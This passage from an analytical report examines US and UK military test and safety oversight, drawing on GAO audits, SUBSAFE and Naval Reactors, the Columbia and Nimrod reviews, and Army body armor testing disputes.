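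GAO had already studied those companies, which build a "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth putting into customers' hands, and improve it in repeated cycles. The auditors took four practices from that work and compared them with the department-wide rules for developmental and operational testing, two related engineering policies, and the test policies of the Air Force, Army and Navy. They left out guidance because programs may ignore it. In GAO's terms, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that changes as data about the real one come in, and a digital thread is a shared source of data on the product throughout its life.

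| Practice | What GAO looked for | What it found in the department-wide test rules |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement | Testers help write the acquisition strategy, the program's overall plan, and can use the digital models | The operational rules call for testers' involvement on every route, the developmental rules only on the software and middle tier routes. Neither deals with access to the models |
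| Repeated testing | Test plans run in cycles and combine developmental with operational testing | Required for software programs. Other programs must do it only for cybersecurity |
| Digital tools | Testers use digital twins and threads | Mentioned, but the rules only ask testers to consider twins for some software programs |
| User feedback | Test plans include an agreement on how users will give their views throughout | Encouraged for urgent purchases, with no process for collecting it regularly |

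The practices were mostly missing from the rules for major programs and the middle tier, where the department spends most of its weapons money. The services' own policies added little. The Air Force and Army required testers to help with acquisition strategies on every route, and the Navy added nothing.

GAO's auditors then read the plans of eight programs, including the F-35 fighter, the Air Force's T-7A training jet, the Army's new assault aircraft and the *Ford*-class carrier. They found no evidence that any of them had used the practices. Officials in nearly half the programs had not asked testers for their views on the acquisition strategy. The eight were not a representative sample, but GAO chose them partly because they seemed likely to use modern tools or methods, which makes the result more striking.

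Testers told GAO that the Air Force sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor because the contract didn't include them. Navy operational testers said that most programs contacted them early enough, but that others delayed while they dealt with technical problems, and that the system gave managers no incentive to call early. Testers could be slow to share information too. Officials at the Air Force's developmental test center said that in the past they had usually shared findings only after the final report was signed, so engineers waited to learn of faults the testers already knew about.

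In 12 of its 13 recommendations, GAO asked the Secretary of Defense to make three changes to department-wide policy and the secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy to make the same changes to their own policies. The policies would require testers to contribute to acquisition strategies, programs to do repeated and integrated testing with digital tools, and agreements with users. In the thirteenth, GAO asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to change its rules so that programs would have to obtain and use the testers' advice.

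The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Its officials accepted that testers should help shape acquisition strategies, but said test policy could not impose this on acquisition staff, so the department would have to carry out the thirteenth recommendation first. The department and the Navy also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and clarified in the final text that delays had several causes. It also compared testing to a canary in a coal mine, because programs often begin with unrealistic promises that tests later expose. In March 2026 GAO still listed all 13 recommendations as open. The department planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026 and its acquisition policies by January 2028.

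GAO's study only compared documents with each other and did not measure whether programs that brought in testers early delivered sooner or hurt fewer of their own troops. The department asked for an estimate of what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not provide one.

### Earlier testing without weaker testers

People who argue that testing should start early, continue throughout and involve the builders often also argue that outside testers should have less power. GAO supports only the first claim. In three of its recommendations, it asked the Director of the Pentagon test office, among others, to write better rules. It also noted that integrated testing can shrink the final operational test but cannot legally replace it.

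The Defense Science Board considered the second claim directly because Congress had asked it to look at reorganizing test oversight. It compared keeping the existing offices, merging developmental and operational oversight under a new director, and moving both kinds of oversight to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The board recommended no change, finding that neither reorganization was likely to make testing faster and that both would sacrifice the independence of operational testing. It also feared that a merger would damage the close working relations between programs and the officials who oversee developmental testing. Its advice carries extra weight because the under secretary who would have gained the most power had commissioned the study.

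Hegseth nevertheless combined the two claims in a broader acquisition memo of November 7, 2025. According to GAO, he told the department to take a more adaptable approach to testing and to reduce test oversight. Both studies support the first instruction, but the board had advised against changes that would weaken independent oversight, and GAO had not asked for them.

### What has to be true for the view to work

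Testing inside a program helps only if the people in charge are free to act on bad news. The Sergeant York's joint reliability tests came close to the ideal of integrated testing, but with its favorable prices about to expire, the Army bought the gun despite early warnings. Embedded testers would need a manager whose budget and contract allow the program to stop, and a way to report their findings to someone other than that manager.

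The users must also be able to refuse delivery. Companies listen to their customers partly because customers can buy from a competitor, but soldiers have no such choice. This difference matters to GAO's argument because GAO borrowed its practices from companies that can lose customers this way.

The user agreement is the nearest military substitute. The Pentagon already requires one for programs on its software route. The agreement commits the program manager to involving users throughout and specifies who decides whether users accept the product and whether it is ready to deploy. The only GAO request the Navy rejected outright was to add such agreements to its test policy. The Navy argued that its rules already required programs to consult fleet operators, and by March 2026 it planned only to recommend that managers invite fleet representatives to test planning meetings. Managers could still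 proceed over those representatives' objections.

Even a signed agreement may leave out the people at risk, because the program manager makes it with the weapon's sponsor, who may work at a headquarters that has wanted the weapon for ten years. A crew that found the gun truck dangerous and refused to take it would still have to persuade the headquarters that had asked for it.

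## The case that technical authority matters more than the reporting line

A crew that refuses a dangerous gun truck can only complain to the headquarters that ordered it. Some engineers and accident investigators would rather give a specialist the power to refuse it. She might have worked on turrets for 15 years and written the standard for how quickly a turret must stop. The program manager would need her signature before any soldier rode in the truck. Supporters of this approach care less about where her office sits on the organization chart than about what she knows, how long she will stay, and whether anyone can overrule her refusal. The Director of the Pentagon test office, by contrast, has a well-protected reporting line but no veto.

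### The loss of the *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never learned the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who headed ship design and engineering at the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), gave Congress the most likely explanation in his *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where spray shorted out electrical equipment. The reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air lines probably froze and blocked them.

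The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During her last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the checks would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were bad. The test worked, but the schedule took priority over finding more bad joints, so a better test would have changed little.

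The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, it set up the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), and it issued the first certification rules that December. It changed those rules 37 times over the next 11 years before collecting them in a manual in 1974.

### Who can stop a submarine

SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Within its limits, the program divides power among three parts of NAVSEA:

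- The program manager runs the construction or overhaul, including its cost and schedule, and collects the evidence that the submarine meets the rules.
- The technical authority sets the rules and decides whether to allow any exception. Its engineers hold warrants, which are formal grants of authority over one subject, and they answer personally for their decisions.
- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits everyone who does the work, including shipyards, contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters.

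The program manager presents the finished package with representatives of the other two offices present. According to Sullivan, any of the three can halt the certification until the others resolve the problem. The Program Executive Officer for Submarines, who heads the organization that buys the submarines, gives each new one its final certification. That officer has to hear out and settle the engineers' objections before signing. This requirement guards against the failure that the reporting lines alone would lead one to expect.

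The Navy requires physical or written evidence, which it calls "objective quality evidence". This includes weld forms, pressure-test results and inspection records signed by the worker. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If they are missing, it has no basis for certification, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy reviews the evidence before sea trials and again before it lets the submarine operate without restrictions. After that, anyone who opens a certified system to repair it must record the work and restore the certification. Many of the designers and senior managers also go on the sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to check the records.

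Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when Sullivan testified, but it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the program would not have prevented.

That is a remarkable fall, but SUBSAFE does not explain all of it. A count that starts in 1915 includes very crude boats, and the Navy also changed its designs, training and operating procedures in these years. The record shows that no certified submarine had sunk, but it is less clear how many sinkings certification prevented.

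The program also decayed. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole program, and in September 1985, 22 years after the program began, it made the safety and quality office an independent organization. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several incidents and breakdowns involved parts that the program covered. The Navy's chief engineer responded by appointing a senior group to review the program, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 made the work more urgent. The review found that people had become complacent and had begun to treat standards as goals. One lesson Sullivan drew was that safety offices need "sufficient authority and organizational freedom", so the Navy itself did not conclude that reporting lines were unimportant.

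### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of nuclear propulsion for American warships, goes further in combining the builder with the safety authority. It handles research, design, construction, testing, training, maintenance and the disposal of old reactors. Its director answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so an admiral cannot easily settle a technical dispute by giving an order. The director serves at least eight years, so a program manager who hopes to wait out a disagreement will probably move on first, and the director will probably still be in office when a bad decision causes trouble.

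By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The Navy's reactor office keeps a written history of the reasons for every technical requirement, so a new engineer who wants to relax one can find out why it exists. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees, managers have to do the critical examination themselves. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), the director at the time credited 55 years of success to a culture of safety. He was assessing his own office, but the reactor record supports his account.

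The early supporters of the Pentagon test office would have found this arrangement hard to accept, because the organization that develops the reactors also sets the limits for using them. It may work partly because Naval Reactors does not have to sell its product to a reluctant customer or depend on winning the next contract. A manager with the same powers who had to deliver the gun truck by a fixed date would be more tempted to misuse them.

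### Why the Columbia board chose the Navy's model

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights over 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that the shuttle program's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The program controlled the schedule, cost, safety work, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. The safety staff depended on the program for most of their money, and they were largely silent while engineers worried about the wing.

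The board compared NASA with three organizations that had mostly avoided accidents with dangerous technology: SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research center that checks Air Force rockets before launch. In the Navy programs, the people in charge of the technical rules did not control the budget or schedule. A submarine program manager needed approval from both the technical authority and the auditors to adjust a safety requirement, while NASA's managers waived theirs more easily. At Naval Reactors, the engineers with technical authority handled safety themselves instead of leaving it to a separate office that could only comment.

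The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority. This body alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board evidently thought engineers needed both the power to refuse and some distance from the program manager.

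The comparison has some weaknesses. The board picked organizations with good records and did not look for similarly structured ones that had failed. Also, a submarine's reactor runs steadily for years, while a launch involves enormous stress over a few minutes. The Aerospace Corporation's numbers are closer to a like-for-like test. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, but the two groups may have differed in many ways besides the checking.

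Knowing about the Navy's system was not enough to change NASA. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange began comparing the two organizations' safety practices in August 2002 and finished its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) that December. Forty NAVSEA staff were at Kennedy Space Center for shuttle safety briefings the week *Columbia* launched.

### Nimrod XV230

The RAF is a harder test, because it once had senior engineers with authority over airworthiness and then lost much of that system. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft of a type the RAF had flown since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed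 during refueling and reached a hot-air duct. The crew could not get to that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic extinguishers.

New rules had recently given the ministry a chance to find the hazard. From September 2002 it required its aircraft to have a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. The ministry's Nimrod project team, a kind of program office, managed the contract and did the last phase. QinetiQ, a privatized former ministry research organization, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review that appears in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

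*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230. The review found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell the ministry how many it had left. The project team gave the job to a fairly junior person, failed to read the reports carefully, and later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. All three organizations assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

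QinetiQ did not build the Nimrod or run the project, and it could have refused to sign. Its place in the organization was therefore reasonable, but nobody there did the engineering work that would have made a refusal likely. SUBSAFE's rule on evidence would have been more useful here than another independent adviser, because under that rule a hazard marked "Open" would have counted as missing paperwork, which is enough to keep a submarine from sailing.

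### How the RAF lost its engineers' authority

The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* covers the years before the fire. A 1998 defense review led the ministry to merge the three services' logistics organizations in 2000, and the chief of the new organization set a target of cutting its costs 20 percent by 2005–06. The ministry also moved its engineers from functional departments, such as airworthiness, that served many aircraft into about 100 project teams. Each team managed one type of equipment, with fewer layers of supervision above it.

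Haddon-Cave thought this change called for more safety checks, since a project team naturally concentrates on cost and delivery. Instead the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a layer of senior officers who had supervised the project leaders. A former senior officer told him that to get ahead by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget", whereas under an earlier chief engineer officers had to be on top of airworthiness.

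The Inspectorate of Flight Safety sent a team to review the Nimrod fleet in 1998. The team warned of low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and steady or rising demands. Ministry staff dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Inspectorate later disappeared, and Haddon-Cave listed it among the safeguards that the ministry had dismantled.

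The case for technical authority is weaker here than it first looks. Engineers introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm, all before the cuts, when the RAF still had its chief engineer and its audits. Reorganization took away the ministry's best chance of finding the fault, but the older system had missed it for decades. Neither system required anyone to prove, with records, that fuel could not reach the duct.

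### What the Military Aviation Authority changed

The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in early 2010, with about 250 staff. According to AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014), its head reported to the ministry's top civil servant, could go to the Defence Secretary, and did not answer to the service chiefs. The authority writes the rules for military flying and audits squadrons and contractors. It also reviews the evidence for a new aircraft's design and decides whether to certify it.

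Under the new rules, some senior officers, called duty holders, are personally liable if an accident happens. An officer who thinks a risk is too great can pass it to a superior, who must decide whether to accept it. By 2014 duty holders had temporarily grounded six types of aircraft to reassess the risks.

Haddon-Cave had also wanted the authority, rather than the individual services, to issue the "release to service", the final permission to fly a new or modified aircraft. The then Defence Secretary refused, so the RAF, Army and Navy each kept that decision. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then the authority's head, described its role at this stage as marking the procurement agency's homework. Ministers can also excuse a program from certification, and the authority expected they would have to do this for the Airseeker, an electronic surveillance aircraft.

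The Airseeker shows why industry complained. The United States had flown the same design for years and delivered the first British aircraft early, in November 2013. That aircraft then stayed on the ground until May 2014 while British officials examined its safety case. The authority wanted type design evidence for 50-year-old airframes, and the Americans would not go back over decades of records. Garwood admitted that his side had trouble explaining its own process. The Army's Watchkeeper drone entered service three years late, partly because of the authority's concerns about its software. AIN also reported delays to the Voyager tanker, but it identified no dangerous fault that the extra scrutiny caught in any of the three aircraft, so it is hard to say whether the delays were worthwhile.

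Officials hired QinetiQ again to evaluate the Airseeker independently. A senior industry manager complained that the firm "gets paid by the number of questions it asks", but it had asked too few about the Nimrod. Someone who can withhold approval will be blamed for an accident but usually not for a delay, so after a disaster it is safest for that person to keep asking questions.

The results since then are mixed. In the Military Aviation Authority's *Defence Air Safety Annual Report* for 2014–15, its director could give only "Limited Assurance" of air safety. The authority's first head was a three-star officer. According to its *About us* page, a two-star officer now leads it as part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also oversees the other defense safety regulators.

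The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) gave only three of eight organizations, including Air Command, a safety rating above "limited". A legal power to refuse is easier to preserve than the staff who can use it well. The regulators called the shortage of qualified and experienced staff the most significant constraint on improvement, and the aviation authority had described the same shortage as a strategic risk about 13 years earlier. The ministry began working under another new structure in April 2026, and the regulators warned that careless changes to the duty holder system could weaken it.

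### Does it take a disaster?

The US Navy created SUBSAFE after the fatal loss of the *Thresher*, and Britain created its aviation authority after that of XV230. But NASA's history shows that deaths may not be enough to make an organization give engineers this much power. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered separate safety offices, and NASA paid for them through the programs they were supposed to oversee. After *Challenger*, investigators recommended a safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office without the authority and abolished the post of chief engineer as it did so. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, the board that investigated *Columbia* made much the same recommendation.

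Naval Reactors is the best counterexample. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced its safety program to the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear-powered ship. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories likewise worked on safer nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear explosion to show the need. Nuclear hazards may be special because officials can easily imagine an accident and know that one could end the enterprise. Naval Reactors also had authority from the start, before contractors and commanders had grown used to working without it.

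The example did not spread easily, even to other systems on the same submarine. The Navy already had a strict safety program for the nuclear reactor on the *Thresher*, but it extended similar discipline to submarines' pipes and ballast systems only after she sank. An official who wanted to give an engineer a veto over the gun truck before anyone had died would have to persuade people who had just watched it shoot down a drone.

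### Technology that changes monthly

A submarine's hull and piping change slowly, and the SUBSAFE method assumes that the Navy knows what a good joint looks like. The rules can change faster. The 37 revisions in 11 years averaged about one every four months, and the Navy later adapted the program to submarines with computerized steering. The difficulty is repeating the certification, because an Air Force software team that releases a change every few hours could not assemble a signed package for each one.

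The usual answer is to certify fewer parts of the system. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out or help the submarine surface, and the Navy has redrawn that boundary as designs improved. For the gun truck, the engineer could insist on approving any change to the software that aims and fires the gun, but let the programmers change the map display every day. This resembles the Defense Science Board's advice to treat safety-critical software separately. This separation depends on proving that a fault in the display cannot affect the gun, which is much harder with software than with a submarine's pipes.

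British regulators have also been sorting drones by risk. In an instruction to military units, the Military Aviation Authority (2026) simplified registration for low-risk small drones and left the rules for higher-risk ones unchanged. According to the UK Defence Journal, a minister told Parliament that officials cleared more than 90 percent of applications to fly drones on military bases within 30 days, and urgent ones in under 24 hours. But these were mostly small reconnaissance drones, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly officials would clear an armed one.

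In February 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence asked companies for evidence on the rules for drones and other autonomous systems, in its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). It wanted rules "as permissive and simple as possible" for fast delivery. It asked for examples of unreasonable cost and delay, but not of hazards that the rules had caught. In July a minister said the department was committed to easing the burden on industry, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* (2026).

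A faster process would still need engineers who understood the technology, and nobody has 15 years' experience in a field that is three years old. Naval Reactors solved this problem by developing the reactors itself and writing the requirements as its staff learned, which left no clear separation between builder and judge. The Military Aviation Authority kept that separation but had to depend on what others told it. A military officer told AIN that Watchkeeper's main contractor, Thales, could not get basic airworthiness data from the Israeli company that had designed the drone. Regulators who lack such information can wait, as they did on Watchkeeper, or sign off without it, as QinetiQ did on the Nimrod.

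## Whether outside testers find more, and what they cost in time

The dispute over whether testers should work outside the program is partly factual. Supporters of outside testers expect them to find faults that a program's own staff would miss or play down. Opponents expect them to find much the same faults, but later, when repairs are slow and expensive. The British aviation cases don't settle the question, but American auditors have gathered more evidence, most of it on the Pentagon test office.

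### The 13-weapon study

Two of the senators who had sponsored the test office, William Roth and Charles Grassley, later asked GAO what difference it had made. For the 1997 study, the auditors chose 13 costly weapons from the Army, Navy and Air Force, at stages from early design to full production. They interviewed 12 of the office's staff and 27 testers from the service test agencies, and checked the answers against documents when they could. They sorted the office's effects into five kinds.

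| Effect of the Pentagon test office | Programs (of 13) | One example |
|---|---|---|
| More testing than the service proposed | 8 | The Navy added full-scale landings to the test plan for the LPD-17 assault ship |
| More realistic conditions | 9 | Only ships' crews operated the Tomahawk cruise missile in its tests |
| Better collection or analysis of data | 7 | Air Force staff, instead of the contractor, extracted test data from the AWACS radar aircraft |
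| A different conclusion from the service's | 5 | The Air Force called Joint STARS, another radar aircraft, suitable with deficiencies, and the office called it unsuitable as tested |
| Further tests after the full-rate production decision | 6 | The F-22 fighter program agreed to test two capabilities that would arrive after the main test |

The Longbow Apache helicopter program showed all five effects. The V-22, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, showed only one, but that one is evidence that outsiders do not always test late. The office was concerned about the blast of air beneath the hovering aircraft, and the program moved its tests of that hazard up from 1999 to 1997.

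The Javelin is an antitank missile that a soldier carries and fires. After its first operational test in 1993, the Army made more than 50 changes to the design. It argued that technical tests had shown the altered missile was fit for combat, and it planned no operational test until 1998, over a year after full-rate production would begin. The office insisted on an operational test before the production decision and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of those missiles stayed in the launch tube when fired because of a badly designed external wiring assembly, which the Army then redesigned. A technical test using missiles that had not been carried would probably have missed the fault.

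The outsiders share credit for the Javelin with the Army's own operational testers, who also wanted another test to check the launch unit's reliability. The office backed them against the program manager.

The Army wanted to drop a brigade of paratroopers quickly from C-17s, which are large transport aircraft. That requires the aircraft to fly close together. The Air Force saw no need to test this before the full-rate production decision, but the office insisted on dropping part of a brigade, with its equipment. Testers learned that turbulence behind the aircraft could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse, which could kill the jumpers. A drop from a single aircraft would probably not have shown this. In 1997 the Army still had not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation. The aircraft had to stay five and a half minutes apart, so a drop that the Army wanted to finish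 in about 30 minutes took two and a half hours.

The Longbow Apache is an older attack helicopter rebuilt with a radar on its mast. The office wanted a fair baseline for judging the new helicopter, so it insisted that a company flying the older Apache take part in the same gunnery trials and mock battles. It also insisted that the Army adopt a criterion of 20 percent improvement. The Longbow scored 300 kills to the older model's 75 and was about eight times more survivable. It never fired on its own side, while the older model did so 34 times.

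The office also demanded strong simulated air defenses. The Longbow variant without the radar could not safely reach its firing positions against them, which raised the question of how many of each variant to buy. The office also noticed that crews had used one firing technique in over half their engagements, although the Army had hardly tested it and did not mention it in its report.

The most direct safety finding concerned the M1A2 tank. In its 1993 test, the turret moved without a command, the .50 caliber machine gun fired by accident, and hot surfaces burned people who touched them. The Army's testers judged the tank suitable, but the office judged it unreliable and unsafe. The Army considered another test unnecessary, but the Secretary of Defense required one at the office's urging. The Army made repairs and tested the tank again in 1995, but the turret still moved on its own. The problems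 stopped only after further design changes, in tests that resumed in July 1996.

Some disagreements were only about wording. When hills blocked the Joint STARS radar, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report". The office objected because the crew could not see anything.

### The services' objections and the study's limits

In nearly all 13 cases, the auditors heard of at least one dispute about testing. The service test agencies said the extra tests were unnecessary for judging the weapon, or unrealistic given their limited resources. Program officials often thought the tests were a poor use of time and money. A Pentagon advisory panel had complained in 1993 that the office supervised too much, demanded too much detail and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. The services also denied that the office had authority over tests after full-rate production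 began.

Yet the heads of the service test agencies supported the office's independence, including an Air Force commander who criticized its handling of several weapons. The agencies' staff told GAO that it was easier to take an unpopular position when the office backed them separately. The office's own staff were less comfortable inside program teams, which the Pentagon had promoted since 1995 as a way to settle disputes early. One described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people trying to reach consensus. Embedded testers may therefore speak less freely than outsiders.

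The study cannot show how often the office improves a test, because the auditors included only programs, 13 in all, that both the office and the service's lead test agency said it had affected. They could not tell whether the extra tests were necessary or worth their cost, or how often a service wrote a better plan because it expected the office to read it. GAO had also taken a position in the debate when it testified in 1994 against reducing the office's powers. The auditors said their method was not rigorous enough to judge cost-effectiveness, but POGO later wrote that the 1997 study had found that operational testing saves money and time.

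The study establishes that the office obtained tests the services had not wanted, and that some of these exposed hazards. It shows much less about whether the findings changed decisions. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the M1A2, the C-17 and Joint STARS although the office had reported that none of them had proved both effective and suitable.

### Fewer government testers, less reliable weapons

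The Pentagon's cuts to its own testing staff provide another kind of evidence. About half the programs that completed initial operational testing after 2000 failed to prove effective, suitable or both. The Defense Science Board task force report *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) found that most of the problems were in suitability, and that poor reliability was the main shortcoming. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008) reported suitability failure rates as high as 80 percent for some kinds of system.

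Over the same period the services had lost many of the people who tested weapons during design:

- The Army's developmental testers included 1,836 soldiers in 1991 and only 61 in 2007. Its civilian testers fell from 5,610 to 3,076, while contractors rose from 3,072 to 4,599.
- The Air Force's test workforce shrank by about 15 percent after 1992, and contractors grew from about 20 to 50 percent of it. Its developmental testers had written about 200 reports a year in the 1980s but wrote only about 50 a year after the mid-1990s.
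- The Navy cut its testers by 10 percent, and they continued to run tests themselves.

The Army's soldier-testers had recent field experience and could tell engineers early how troops would use a weapon. Without them, the Army had to borrow soldiers from busy units. The board also found that contractors did a significant amount of developmental testing without enough government oversight, and that officials sometimes had limited access to the contractors' data.

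But the board blamed a change in how programs developed weapons more than it blamed the loss of testers. Until the mid-1990s many programs had practiced "reliability growth", running a system from the start of development and immediately fixing whatever broke. Programs that did this in the 1980s increased the average time between failures fourfold. Most programs then dropped the practice, partly to save money and partly because the people who understood it had left. One large buying organization cut its reliability staff from 50 to five. The board warned that "no amount of testing will compensate" for a program that plans reliability badly.

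The period is also hard to interpret because, at the same time, the Pentagon dropped many military standards, software grew more complex, and experienced engineers retired from industry as well as government. The Navy provides a rough check, since it kept most of its testers. It found programs suitable in only 67 percent of 264 operational test events between fiscal 1999 and 2007, so keeping the testers was evidently not enough to ensure suitability.

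Both sides can cite the board's findings. Government developmental testers were independent of the contractor, but they usually worked for the service that wanted the weapon, and they were valuable because they were involved early. The operational testers who reported the failures were more independent but tested later. The board found that the officials who certified a system as ready for its operational test usually knew of its major shortcomings, and that these rarely delayed the test. DOT&E made the same complaint about fiscal 2015, but added that operational tests had also found problems that earlier testing missed.

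A program also needs time to act on what testers find. According to DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* (2011), half of the programs that set aside time for corrections met their reliability targets, compared with 22 percent of those that did not. Better-run programs may be more likely to set aside time, which could explain part of the difference.

### Body armor

Body armor comes closer to an experiment, because the Army tested similar ceramic vest plates under two arrangements within about two years. Before production, a new plate design must pass a "first article test". Testers strap the plate to a block of clay that stands in for the body, shoot the plate, check whether the bullet went through and measure the dent in the clay. A dent deeper than 43 millimeters means a higher risk of internal injury and death.

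In the first arrangement, the Army office that bought the armor, Program Executive Office Soldier, was also in charge of the tests. A private laboratory fired the shots, and an official in that office scored the results. According to the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Testing Requirements for Body Armor* (2009), the office had written its own scoring system because industry could not meet the published one. A design failed if it collected more than six penalty points, or if the first shot left a dent of 48 millimeters or more.

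On one contract, eight of 21 tests ended in a pass. The Inspector General's auditors believed that three of the eight should have been failures:

- In February 2007 the laboratory fired some shots faster than the rules specified. The plates stopped them, so the rules counted those shots as fair. The laboratory tested extra plates anyway, and the official scored the extra plates. The design got 5.5 points instead of 7.
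- In July 2007 the laboratory used a formula that the buying office had approved by email, without the contracting officer's consent. It reduced a 48-millimeter dent to 44.
- In September 2007 the official left out a medium plate that had done badly and counted an extra-large one. The design got 4 points instead of 6.5. In 17 other tests he had counted plates of the wrong size.

The official could not document why he had chosen some plates and disregarded others. The auditors could not judge a fourth test because the laboratory had not recorded the original measurement. The auditors recommended that the Army recall 16,413 sets of plates, but they did not examine whether the plates were unsafe.

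The Pentagon test office sided with the Army. It found significant problems with the paperwork but concluded that the disputed designs in the Army's inventory had met the specification. The auditors replied that the office had reviewed only three of the 21 tests, so it could not have seen how differently the official had treated similar cases. The outside tester was more lenient than the auditors, so independence from the buyer does not guarantee strictness. The Secretary of the Army also disagreed with the auditors but ordered the plates collected until the Deputy Secretary of Defense could rule on the dispute.

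A manufacturer whose armor had failed accused the buying office and the private laboratory of bias, so the Army moved the next round of tests to its own Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. The center had not tested this armor for the buying office since the 1990s. The buying office decided not to supervise the tests, to avoid any appearance of bias.

Auditors who watched the Army's body armor tests for GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) saw many mistakes but no bias against any manufacturer. In the first round, from February to June 2008, the testers measured each dent at the point of aim instead of at its deepest point. With correct measurements, at least two of the eight designs that passed would have failed. The Army then awarded contracts worth over $8 billion in total.

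After objections, the center repeated the tests late in 2008, this time with the buying office's experts present. The testers corrected some errors but now rounded measurements down, which let two designs pass. They also scored one complete penetration as partial, which let a third pass. They left clay out in cold rain, and someone deleted test data by accident. Four of the five designs that passed would have failed in one round or the other under the written rules.

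The auditors wrote that the errors may have gone unnoticed partly because the buying office was absent from the first round. The office's officials later agreed that they should have been more involved. Keeping the buyer away removed a motive for leniency but also people who knew the test well.

The two sets of results cannot be compared exactly because the designs and rules differed, and the auditors studied records in one case and watched every stage in the other. But in both arrangements, the errors that changed a result let a weak design pass, and people running or scoring the test changed the rules without the approval they needed. The most relevant remedy for such unapproved changes is the Navy submarine program's requirement that an engineer with a warrant approve every exception.

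The Army disputed the importance of these findings. Its officials told GAO that no death was attributable to the armor already in use failing to protect as promised. The auditors had recommended that outside ballistics experts review the new results, but the Pentagon refused. In the U.S. Army's *Army says body armor safe, despite GAO report*, an official admitted "challenges" with the test rules but said the armor was safe. At the time of the audit, the Army had not issued any of the new plates to soldiers.

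The Inspector General had also found that the Army and Special Operations Command used different criteria for the same bullets, and the Pentagon test office agreed to write a common procedure. By the time of the DoD Inspector General's *Followup Audit* (2014), first article testing was standard across the department.

### Time spent testing and time spent on repairs

Suppose the Army plans a four-month operational test of the gun truck. A test range closes for a month, so the test takes five. The testers find that the ammunition can catch fire, and the redesign takes 14 months. The truck is now 15 months late. Running the test caused one month of that delay and the redesign caused the rest, so a program manager would be wrong to blame all of it on testing.

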